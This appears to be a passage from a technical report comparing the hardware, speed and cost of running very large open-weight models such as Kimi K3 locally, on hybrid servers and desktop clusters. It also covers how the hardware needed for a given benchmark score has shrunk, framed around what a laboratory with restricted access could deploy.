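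A second user got a much slower result with 512 GB of memory, a Threadripper PRO workstation processor and two RTX 6000 cards, averaging 0.23 tokens a second on K3, according to Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. At the original precision, that speed corresponds to reading about 6 GB of experts a second, which is typical of a good solid-state drive and far below what system memory can deliver. Most likely, the model did not fit in memory. If so, insufficient memory explains most of the drop from 4 tokens a second to 0.23, and adding more would help this user far more than a faster processor.

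Older servers might do about as well as the first user's machine. On Moonshot AI's download page, one user proposed running K3 on two second-hand AMD processors with 1.5 terabytes of DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The user estimated 3 to 6 tokens a second but had not built the machine, and others replied that the memory alone would cost far more than the plan allowed. A participant with a similar Intel server measured the speed of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model, quantized to 2 bits. It generated about 15 tokens a second on the CPUs alone and more than 30 with two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

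### Running from disk or Optane memory

An operator can also run K3 from disk on purpose. WASTE, an open-source program that its developers described in another discussion on Moonshot AI's page, keeps the always-active weights in memory, compressed to about 27 GB, and reads each token's experts from a solid-state drive. At 3 bits per weight, the experts for each token take up about 17 GB. A MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second and spent more than half of the generation time reading from the drive.

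A laptop can therefore run K3, but too slowly for most practical purposes. An answer of 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would take about four hours. The program processes prompts at 0.47 tokens a second, so reading the equipment manual would take about five days. Moving the experts to an external USB drive slows decoding to about 13 seconds per token.

Intel's discontinued Optane modules fit into a server's memory slots and are slower than ordinary memory but faster than a solid-state drive. According to NovaKnown, a Reddit user reported running Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens a second on 768 GB of Optane, 192 GB of DDR4 and an inexpensive RTX 3060 graphics card. K3 at 4 bits would need about twice as much Optane and would probably be slower, since it reads more data per token.

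The table compares the single-machine results for one user.

| Hardware | Model | Bits per weight | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 EPYC 9355, 1.15 TB DDR5, 2 RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 8 | 1,800 | 21.5 |
| Same server | Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 8 | – | 22.4 |
| 1 EPYC 9175F, 768 GB DDR5, no GPU used | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | about 4 | 24 | 12.9 |
| 768 GB Optane, 192 GB DDR4, RTX 3060 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | – | – | about 4 |
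| 768 GB DDR5, 2 RTX 5090 | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | about 2.6 | 50–70 | about 4 |
| Threadripper PRO, 512 GB DDR5, 2 RTX 6000 | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | – | – | 0.23 |
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB, internal drive | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 3 (experts) | 0.47 | 0.33 |

### Why several users at once are a problem

All these speeds are for a single user. Each additional user's requests activate mostly different experts, as on accelerators, but a hybrid server has much less spare memory bandwidth. Its CPUs already spend most of their time reading expert weights for the first user.

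Wang and colleagues partly got around this by alternating between two users, so that the GPU processes one user's attention layers while the CPUs process the other's experts. Total output rose from 21.5 to 33.6 tokens a second, or 16.8 per user. With KTransformers, the speed per user fell from 22.7 to 13.6. Adding more users increases total output very little, because two users already keep the CPUs busy nearly all the time. With six users, the server produced about 35 tokens a second in total, or fewer than 6 each.

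The formula for distinct experts explains this result well. It predicts that six users of DeepSeek-R1 need about 5.5 times as much expert data per step as one user, which would limit the server to about 39 tokens a second. If thirty engineers used K3 at once on a similar server, the CPUs would have to read about 600 GB for each step, and each engineer would get at most about 1.2 tokens a second. The server would produce about 3 million tokens a day, compared with 12.7 million for the sixteen H200s. Additional servers would help by adding memory bandwidth, but each would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory to hold its own copy of K3.

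Users with similar requests would do better. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 simultaneous requests to a 35-billion-parameter model used only 27 experts in a layer, while the formula predicts about 136. All the requests were questions from the same multiple-choice test, which may be why they shared so many experts. Unrelated questions from engineers would probably share fewer.

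Their measurements also showed that some experts received 23 tokens and others only one. Every expert takes equally long to copy to the GPU, but copying a little-used one saves the CPU almost no work, so Lv and colleagues' system copies only the busiest experts and leaves the rest to the CPU. It raised decode throughput by an average of 31% over the best existing system, which is useful but far too little to serve thirty people.

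Other programs on the same server also slow the model down. In *APTO*, Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a PC that was also doing CPU-intensive work such as compiling software. With KTransformers, each token took 3.6 times as long as when the model ran alone. They reduced the slowdown by having the CPU and GPU each take the next expert as soon as they finish one, so the GPU does more when the CPU is busy. A weapons laboratory whose agents write and test simulation code would face the same slowdown, and would do better to run the simulations on separate machines.

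## Reports from clusters of consumer GPUs and desktop machines

An operator can split a model's weights across several connected machines when no single machine available is large enough. Hobbyists, reviewers and manufacturers have done this with Apple's Mac Studio and with small AI computers built around AMD and NVIDIA chips. These machines sit on a desk, plug into an ordinary wall socket and need no special cooling. Four of them can run K3, although slowly. Most of the evidence comes from one person testing for a few hours or days.

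### Two ways to split a model

The simpler way is to split the model by layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. With four machines, each holds about a quarter of K3's 93 layers. Each machine runs its layers and passes the token's intermediate values to the next. For K3 these are 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes each, which even cheap Ethernet carries almost instantly. But with one user, three of the four machines are always idle, so the cluster generates text no faster than a single machine with enough memory. With several users, the machines can process different users' tokens at the same time, which raises total output but doesn't make any individual answer arrive sooner.

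Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, so they all read their share of the weights at once. They then combine their results, usually once after attention and once after the experts. For K3 that makes 186 exchanges per token, and the machines can't continue until each exchange is complete. Jeff Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, puts the delay between linked Macs at about 300 microseconds over an ordinary connection. The exchanges alone would therefore take 56 milliseconds per token, limiting K3 to 18 tokens a second even if the calculations took no time.

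In December 2025, Apple added RDMA (remote direct memory access) to macOS for Macs joined by Thunderbolt 5 cables, which reduced the delay between machines to under 50 microseconds. RDMA lets one machine read another's memory without going through the usual network software. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) reports that Kimi K2 runs at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

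Long prompts also require a high-capacity link. Splitting K3 within layers requires exchanging about 2.7 MB per prompt token, or more than 530 GB for the 200,000-token equipment manual. That would take at least 14 minutes over 5-gigabit Ethernet. If K3 were split by layers instead, each link would carry about 3 GB, which would take 5 seconds.

As with accelerators, splitting each layer across machines requires dividing K3's dimensions evenly, so a cluster that does this can have two, four, eight or sixteen machines but not three.

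### Mac Studios

In a Mac Studio, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can use far more than the few dozen gigabytes on a graphics card. The 2025 model, with the M3 Ultra chip, offered up to 512 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 819 GB a second. The M5 Ultra, which Apple (2026) announced in August, has the same maximum capacity and a bandwidth of 1.2 TB a second.

In December 2025, Geerling tested four M3 Ultra Macs lent by Apple. Two had 512 GB of memory and two had 256 GB, for a total of 1.5 terabytes, and together they cost just under $40,000. Geerling says they ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter Moonshot model that takes up more than 600 GB, at around 30 tokens a second. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the exact figures from his charts, 21.6 tokens a second on two Macs and 28.3 on four. Geerling reports a power draw of under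 250 watts, apparently for each Mac, so the cluster would have used less than a kilowatt.

His results for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1 help explain why doubling the machines adds so little. One Mac generated 21.1 tokens a second, two generated 27.8 and four generated 32.5. These speeds fit a pattern in which each token takes about 23 milliseconds of work that the machines share and about 25 milliseconds that stays the same however many there are. An M3 Ultra needs about 23 milliseconds to read DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters at 4 bits, so the shared work is probably this reading. The fixed 25 milliseconds is present even on a single Mac, so it must come mostly from the software, not the cables. If the pattern held, adding more M3 Ultras would never push the speed past about 40 tokens a second with that software.

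The hardware reviewer Alex Ziskind has run K3 on four M3 Ultra-class Macs with 512 GB of memory each. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes the test. Six Thunderbolt cables connected each Mac directly to the other three. The model was compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.4 bits per parameter, which kept all 896 experts but probably reduced accuracy. It processed prompts at about 238 tokens a second and generated text at about 14.7. MindStudio sells AI software and is reporting someone else's test. Its article wrongly describes K3's original release as 8-bit, so the smaller details may also be unreliable.

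Two Macs could probably run this version at a lower speed, although MindStudio says they would not leave enough room for context. The four machines used about 800 GB in total, two would have 1,024 GB, and K3's cache for the equipment manual takes up only 5.5 GB on each machine.

Meta designed Muse Spark Open with desktop machines in mind. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), Meta says that two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each can hold the entire model and behave like one computer with a terabyte of memory. At 4 bits per parameter the model would need about 410 GB and fit on one Mac, so Meta probably meant an 8-bit version. The statement gives no speed, but Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports more than 36 tokens a second on four M5 Ultras, with 8,192 tokens of context and each layer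 split across the machines. Meta and Apple worked together on this, and both had a product to promote.

### AMD and NVIDIA desktop machines

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and NVIDIA's DGX Spark also share memory between CPU and GPU, but each machine has at most 128 GB. A cluster therefore needs four of them to match the memory of one Mac with 512 GB.

AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes four Framework Desktop computers running Kimi K2.5, compressed to 375 GB at 2 bits per parameter. AMD's engineer used llama.cpp to split the model by layers across the machines, which were connected by 5-gigabit Ethernet. Changing the Linux settings let each GPU use 120 GB of memory instead of the 96 GB allowed by the machine's set-up menu. The cluster generated 9.5 tokens a second with an empty context. With 8,192 tokens loaded, it generated 8.3 a second, or 3.5 without an optimised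 attention kernel. Eight such machines could hold K3's 861 GB version, but with a split by layers K3 would run more slowly than K2.5 because each token requires reading more data.

Some hobbyists prefer the DGX Spark for K3 because it has much better network ports. In July, a user on Moonshot AI's page called sixteen of them the best way for an individual or small organisation to run the model, at a little over $100,000 and up to 2,500 watts. The user dismissed AMD's machines because they lack proper networking. Sixteen Sparks have 2,048 GB of memory, enough for K3 at its original precision. The user gave no speed, but each Spark reads 273 GB a second from memory, so sixteen could generate at most about 32 tokens a second if each layer is split across all the machines, or about 2 if each machine holds different layers.

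The table gives the measured results for clusters, all apparently with one user.

| Machines | Model | Size or precision | Split | Prompt reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB each | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 2 bits, 375 GB | by layers | up to 101 | 8.3–9.5 |
| 2 Mac Studio M3 Ultra | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | over 600 GB | within layers | – | 21.6 |
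| 4 Mac Studio M3 Ultra | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | over 600 GB | within layers | – | 28.3 |
| 4 Mac Studio, 512 GB each | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | about 2.4 bits, 817 GB | within layers | 238 | 14.7 |
| 4 Mac Studio M5 Ultra | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | – | within layers | – | over 36 |

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards have fast memory but little of it. An RTX 5090 reads 1.8 terabytes a second, more than an M5 Ultra, but holds only 32 GB. The 861 GB version of K3 would fill 27 of them, leaving almost no memory for processing prompts. A more practical cluster would have 32, perhaps eight in each of four hosts. At 575 watts each, the cards would draw about 18 kilowatts, compared with 11 for eight GB300s, which hold the full model.

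The cards also have no fast link to one another. They exchange data through the motherboard inside a host and over a network between hosts. The best layout would probably be the one in NVIDIA's H200 recipe, which splits each layer only across GPUs in the same host.

Most people who run very large models with gaming cards therefore use hybrid inference on one host. The latest example, in Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, reached 3.11 tokens a second with K3. Professional workstation cards are easier to combine because they have more memory. StorageReview's *RAM, GPU, and Storage for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a liquid-cooled tower with eight 96 GB cards. Their combined 768 GB would hold the full Kimi K2.6, or K3 at 2 bits per parameter with about 57 GB to spare.

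### Long prompts and agents

A desktop cluster can generate text at a comfortable reading speed but take many minutes to start answering, because it is slow to process the prompt. This stage, called prefill, depends on arithmetic speed, and desktop machines are much slower at arithmetic than data-centre chips. Simon Willison quotes estimates from EXO Labs, which makes clustering software, of 26 trillion operations a second for the M3 Ultra and 100 trillion for the DGX Spark. An H200 can do nearly 1,000 trillion. Four M3 Ultras together have about two thirds of one H200's memory bandwidth but a tenth of its arithmetic speed.

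K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so four M3 Ultras could read at most 500 tokens a second. Ziskind got a respectable 238, almost half of that limit. At that speed, the cluster would take at least 14 minutes to read the equipment manual. The wait grows faster than the length of the prompt. In AMD's tests, its cluster took 40 seconds to produce the first token after a 4,096-token prompt and 239 seconds after one four times as long.

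Slow input processing affects agents most. A coding agent reads files, test results and its own earlier steps, then writes a short command and reads the outcome. A typical request in SemiAnalysis' agent tests has 88,000 tokens of input, which Ziskind's cluster would need about six minutes to read from scratch, plus 28 seconds to write the answer. Software can cache the earlier text so that the cluster usually has to read only what is new, but a 10,000-token error log would still take 42 seconds. If the agent switches to another task or rewrites the start of its context, the cluster may have to read everything again.

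Ziskind gave the cluster a detailed specification for a web application, and the agent took about four hours to build it. In that time, the cluster could write about 210,000 tokens or read 3.4 million. MindStudio's *Kimi K3 vs Abacus Supercomputer local AI* attributes the time to slow reading and modest writing speed. A cloud service finished the same job in about 15 minutes, but it used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the 16-fold difference does not measure the hardware alone. Four hours may be acceptable to a weapons laboratory for an overnight job, but it would be a serious handicap for engineers who have to correct the agent several times a day.

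Newer Macs should narrow the gap. Apple says the M5 Ultra reads prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra because its GPU cores now have dedicated circuits for matrix arithmetic. If K3 gained that much, four M5 Ultras would read about 950 tokens a second and finish the manual in under four minutes. Writing would speed up by at most half, to about 22 tokens a second, in line with the increase in memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compared one M5 Ultra with a Dell machine nearly identical to the DGX Spark. The test ran a model with only 27 billion parameters on recorded agent tasks that consist mostly of prompt reading. The Mac finished in just under half the time and used about 16% less energy.

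EXO Labs combined the two kinds of machine, using two DGX Sparks to process the prompt and a Mac Studio to generate the answer. The Sparks sent the KV cache to the Mac layer by layer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Nvidia DGX Spark systems fused with M3 Ultra Mac Studio* reports that this was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone. However, the model had only 8 billion parameters, so every machine could easily hold a copy. With K3, the Sparks would need their own full copy of the model, which would require at least eight Sparks even at 817 GB. Sending the cache would be easy, since the manual's 5.5 GB cache would take about five seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet.

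Bad software can cause longer delays than slow chips. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that llama.cpp took roughly 30 minutes to produce a first token at very long context on an RTX 5090, even though the card has ample compute. The testers concluded that something was broken and switched to vLLM.

### Prices and availability in late 2026

Memory now accounts for most of the cost of a desktop cluster. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499 in March 2025 and starts at $22,299 today, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). The upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB cost about $10 per added gigabyte on the older machine and costs about $37 on the new one.

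The increase comes largely from demand for data-centre accelerators. Memory manufacturers have moved production to the high-bandwidth memory these accelerators use, which needs about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary DDR5. Tom's Hardware's *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for memory would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected little relief before 2027 or 2028. Higher memory prices also raise the cost of the terabyte servers used for hybrid inference.

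Apple withdrew the Mac option with 512 GB of memory in March and the 256 GB option by May. Large-memory configurations returned several months later with the M5 Ultra, but in November Tom's Hardware reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks. Other desktop machines have become more expensive. A Dell version of the DGX Spark with 4 terabytes of storage now costs about $10,000, so sixteen would cost about $160,000, well above the user's estimate in July.

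The table compares systems that hold K3. The desktop figures are purchase prices, while the data-centre figures are the cost of five years of ownership at SemiAnalysis' hourly rates for a very large cloud company.

| System | Memory | Cost | Version of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Mac Studio M5 Ultra | 1,024 GB | $45,000 | 817 GB, with little room to spare |
| 4 Mac Studio M5 Ultra | 2,048 GB | $89,000 | full |
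| 16 DGX Spark-class machines | 2,048 GB | $160,000 | full |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2,300 GB | $526,000 | full |
| 8 NVIDIA GB300 | 2,300 GB | $810,000 | full |

Four Macs cost about a ninth as much as eight GB300s. For one user, the GB300s run K3 at 111 tokens a second, five to eight times as fast as a Mac cluster, so the Macs are at least as good a buy. For a whole laboratory, the Macs are a much worse buy. If 32 people used the full K3 at once on four M5 Ultras, the machines would have to read about 745 GB at each step, which would limit each person to about 6 tokens a second before the usual losses. In NVIDIA's test with drafting, each set of eight GB300s gave 18 users 56 tokens a second each.

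### Keeping a cluster running

The tests show that K3 and several trillion-parameter models run on commercially available machines at speeds one person can use. They are much weaker evidence that a cluster could serve an institute for a year. Geerling, who was using pre-release software, had crashes so often that he was glad to have a script that rebooted all four Macs. *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios*, a user's guide on Hugging Face, describes a setup that took many hours and several reboots to get working smoothly.

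Someone has to restart each Mac in recovery mode to turn on RDMA, and Geerling found no way to install a system upgrade without clicking through it on the screen. There are no Thunderbolt 5 switches, so every Mac needs a cable to every other one, and the plugs don't lock. Geerling had seen no RDMA cluster with more than four Macs. A patient technician could work around these problems at an isolated site, but would have to do so without Apple's help.

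The longest test, Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, covers more than a month with a single Mac, including uninterrupted eight-hour sessions. A cluster is more likely to fail, because a model split across several machines stops when any one of them does. If each machine works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a cluster of four is up 96% of the time and a cluster of sixteen only 85%. A laboratory that depended on four Macs would want a fifth as a spare, which would cost another $22,299.

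## How the hardware needed for a given capability has changed

Today's largest open-weight model needs about twice as much memory as the largest in 2024. But small models have improved so much that one that fits on a single graphics card now beats every model released in 2024 on a standard test of science questions. The hardware a laboratory needs therefore depends on whether it wants the best model it can download or one good enough for a particular job.

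### The largest models

The table lists the sizes of the largest open-weight models at the precision their developers published. Willison gives the download sizes of Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking. The Llama and DeepSeek sizes are the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active per token | Published precision | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
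| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 16 bits | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 bits | about 670 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 bits | 1,030 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4 bits (experts) | 594 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4 bits (experts) | 1,560 GB |

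K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama but needs less than twice the memory, because developers moved from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and then to 4. They have now used most of the savings available from this approach. K3 needs 2.6 times as much memory as K2 Thinking, which was released less than nine months earlier and also stores its experts at 4 bits. Halving memory again would require 2-bit weights, which noticeably reduce quality unless the developer trains the model for them. If models keep growing, their memory needs will probably grow nearly as fast.

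Growth in model size has paused since July, however. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in August, the largest available after K3 and K3.1 Pro. MiniMax's unreleased M4 is also slightly smaller than K3.

For a buyer of current servers, running the largest model now takes one server instead of two. The standard server of 2024 had eight H100s and 640 GB of memory, so Llama at 16 bits needed two of them. K3 fits in one server with eight B300s. An operator who still has only H100s needs more chips than before, thirty-two for K3 compared with sixteen for Llama.

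The newer models also generate text faster on the same memory. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so a two-processor server that reads 440 GB a second could produce at most about 0.6 tokens a second, compared with about three for K3.

### The same score with less memory

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected scores for several dozen small open-weight models up to August 2025. The scores include results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The data show how quickly the memory needed to reach one particular score fell. The memory figures here use Epoch's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit files.

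| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 18 GB | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 15 billion | 8 GB | 60 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 4.4 GB | 61 | 74 |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 2.3 GB | 61 | 52 |

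The memory needed for a GPQA score of about 60 fell to one-eighth in a little over six months. However, Hunyuan 4B, in the last row, matched the others on GPQA but scored more than 20 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Differences in how people ran the tests may explain some of that gap, but a model that matches others on one test may still be less capable in general.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year for frontier models. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between providers, which do little to help a laboratory that cannot buy the chips or use the providers.

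### Epoch's estimate for a single graphics card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch estimated the time between the best AI models reaching a level of performance and a model that fits on one consumer GPU matching it. They first calculated the largest model each card could hold, allowing 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for the software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

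They then fitted a straight line to the top scores over time for models under the limit, and another for all models, and measured the average gap between the two lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

Individual models fit the estimate. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 on GPQA in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74 in July 2025. The four measures are not fully independent, because the index at that time included both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes rather than correct answers, gives the longest lag, but the small models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

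Somala and Emberson think the lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months, because small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. Their memory allowance is also tight for reasoning models, which can generate 20,000 tokens before finishing. They estimate that a cache for that many tokens would take 15 GiB, which would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But they excluded models that keep some weights in system memory, and including them would shorten the lag.

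Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, *Open-weight models*, includes no later version of this estimate, but Epoch has updated its figures for open models of any size. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

The May data also allow a rough check on the single-card estimate. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which was released in February 2026 and fits on an RTX 5090, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The Qwen model's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, but the result is within Epoch's original range.

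A test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis suggests a shorter lag. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 42 on the test, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 was only six months older, although medium was not its best setting.

### Scores and memory in late 2026

Small models do less well in newer rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index in July. A month later, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has about sixty times as many parameters. Willison called it "a truly astonishing model."

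Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder. In a ranking reported in October, K3 scored 44, GLM-5.3-Flash 42, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39 and Qwen3.8 27B 34. The table gives November's scores, from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, with the memory each model would need at about 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory (calculated, except K3.1 Pro) | Intelligence Index |
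|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 420 GB | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 300 GB | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 410 GB | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | 20 |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 270 GB | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 65 GB | 14 |

Qwen's weights did not change between August and November, so its fall from 52 to 20 reflects the new tests. Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index for this reason. The gap between models within each version is more informative. Qwen was 5 points behind K3 in the summer and 10 behind in October, and it is now 26 behind K3.1 Pro. Some of the last increase is because K3.1 Pro is better than K3, but most likely the older index was also too easy to distinguish the models well. Epoch's 2025 estimate relied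 partly on a still older version and may have the same weakness.

Qwen still beats Beam, which needs 18 times as much memory. Parameter count is a poor guide to quality across developers.

For an operator without enough memory to run K3.1 Pro, the models in the middle of the table matter more than the single-card models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs about a fifth of K3.1 Pro's memory and would fit on one Mac Studio with 512 GB. It uses only 16 billion parameters per token, so an ordinary server that reads memory at 440 GB a second could generate at most roughly 27 to 50 tokens a second, depending on how many of those parameters are stored at 8 bits.

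GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need only about 170 GB. November's ranking does not include it, but Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives it 319 on a second scale that combines results from many tests, compared with 323 for GLM-5.3 and 341 for K3.1 Pro. October's two-point gap between GLM-5.3-Flash and K3 therefore probably overstated how close the smaller model is to the top.

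Small models can match a given capability with less memory partly because they write more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* calls the model very verbose, and its figures for speed and time per task imply about 110,000 tokens per index task, against about 71,000 for K3.1 Pro. Qwen would still finish sooner on cheap hardware. An RTX 5090 running at three quarters of its theoretical speed could write Qwen's 110,000 tokens in about 20 minutes, while four Mac Studios running K3 at 14.7 tokens a second would need 80 minutes for K3.1 Pro's 71,000.

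### What a general score leaves out

A model stores facts in its parameters, so a small model has room for fewer of them. Tunguz, an investor who uses Qwen3.8 27B for his own agent, argues that small models compensate by reasoning more. That works for problems the model can solve from principles, but not for facts it must already have stored, such as the properties of an obscure alloy.

Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 52 on the Intelligence Index of the time, the same score as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1-0528. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly, compared with 16.8% for the larger gpt-oss-120b and 70% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the gpt-oss models lacked an answer, they almost always made one up, which is worse for an engineer than no answer.

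The current index gives this weakness limited weight. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half the score comes from office work and coding, and 10% from accuracy in recalling facts. The tests are also mainly in English, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles Korean or Persian technical documents.

Developers may also tune small models to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch suspects. Developers commonly train small models on larger models' answers, and if those answers cover problems like those in a benchmark, scores can rise faster than general ability. Nobody has measured how much of small models' progress comes from this.

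The measured gap between models on science questions depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Design for Online's *Qwen* lists Qwen3.5-27B at 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, apparently without reasoning, well above o1's 75%. On the much harder HLE, it scored 13.2%. The similar Qwen3.6-35B scored 83.4% on GPQA and 19.6% on HLE in NVIDIA's tests. K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA, about 10 points higher than Qwen3.6-35B, and 43.5% on HLE, more than twice as high. Different organisations ran these tests and may have used different sets of HLE questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole HLE gap.

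The science part of the new index is even harder. It includes research tasks in a terminal and physics problems that resemble unsolved ones. Raschka calculates that Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, scores only 13 out of 100 on the science part, compared with 41 on office work. He does not give separate scores for a single-card model. A weapons laboratory would have to test candidate models on its own problems, which would be cheap because the model files are free.

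### "Closed by hardware"

*Downloadable Doesn't Mean Deployable* (Langer, 2026) discusses the phrase "Open Weights, closed by hardware," which spread among users after K3's release. They were complaining that only people who own a data centre can run a model this large, even when its weights are published. Langer calculates that Qwen3.8-Max would fill nine H200s at 4 bits before storing any of the user's text. In practice, most people and firms can use such a model only as a cloud service.

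Langer argues that a workstation can now run models as capable as last year's best. For example, Qwen3.6-27B runs on one RTX 4090 and solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while its 397-billion-parameter predecessor solved 76.2%. Tunguz goes further, saying a laptop can run a model as capable as nearly any in the cloud. August's index gave that claim some support, but November's does not. Tunguz also calculates that matching GPT-4o on an old coding test takes 450 times fewer parameters after 23 months, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, so the factor is a guess.

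Langer concludes that both sides are right about different classes of model. That seems correct for businesses, many of which need only document search and some help with code. It fits a state less well, because the complaint comes from people who would have to pay for the hardware themselves, and $89,000 worth of Mac Studios can hold the full K3. A government that can get them can still use the largest models, although it may be unable to serve many people with them.

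### A programme with a fixed need

Suppose a laboratory needs help with one kind of task, such as converting old simulation code, and K3 is just good enough. The hardware needed for that task can fall but cannot rise, because the laboratory can keep K3's files indefinitely and the same machine will run them equally well in 2030. If someone publishes a smaller model that does the job, the laboratory can load it from a disk and serve more engineers with the chips it already has.

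If the best open models trail the frontier by four months and single-card models trail it by 6 to 12, as Epoch's figures suggest, a single-card model should match K3 roughly two to eight months after K3's release, between late September 2026 and late March 2027. In October's ranking, Qwen3.8 27B was still ten points behind K3. The forecast applies only to what benchmarks measure, and the wait could be much longer for tasks that depend on rare knowledge, unless the laboratory can supply the missing facts from its own documents.

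A bigger problem is that no one has established which score corresponds to useful help with weapons work. The trend shows how quickly the hardware requirement falls once a model can do a task, but not whether any model can do it. Hardware stopped mattering some time ago for any task that GPT-4o could already do well enough, but for a task beyond K3.1 Pro, more memory won't help until a better model appears.

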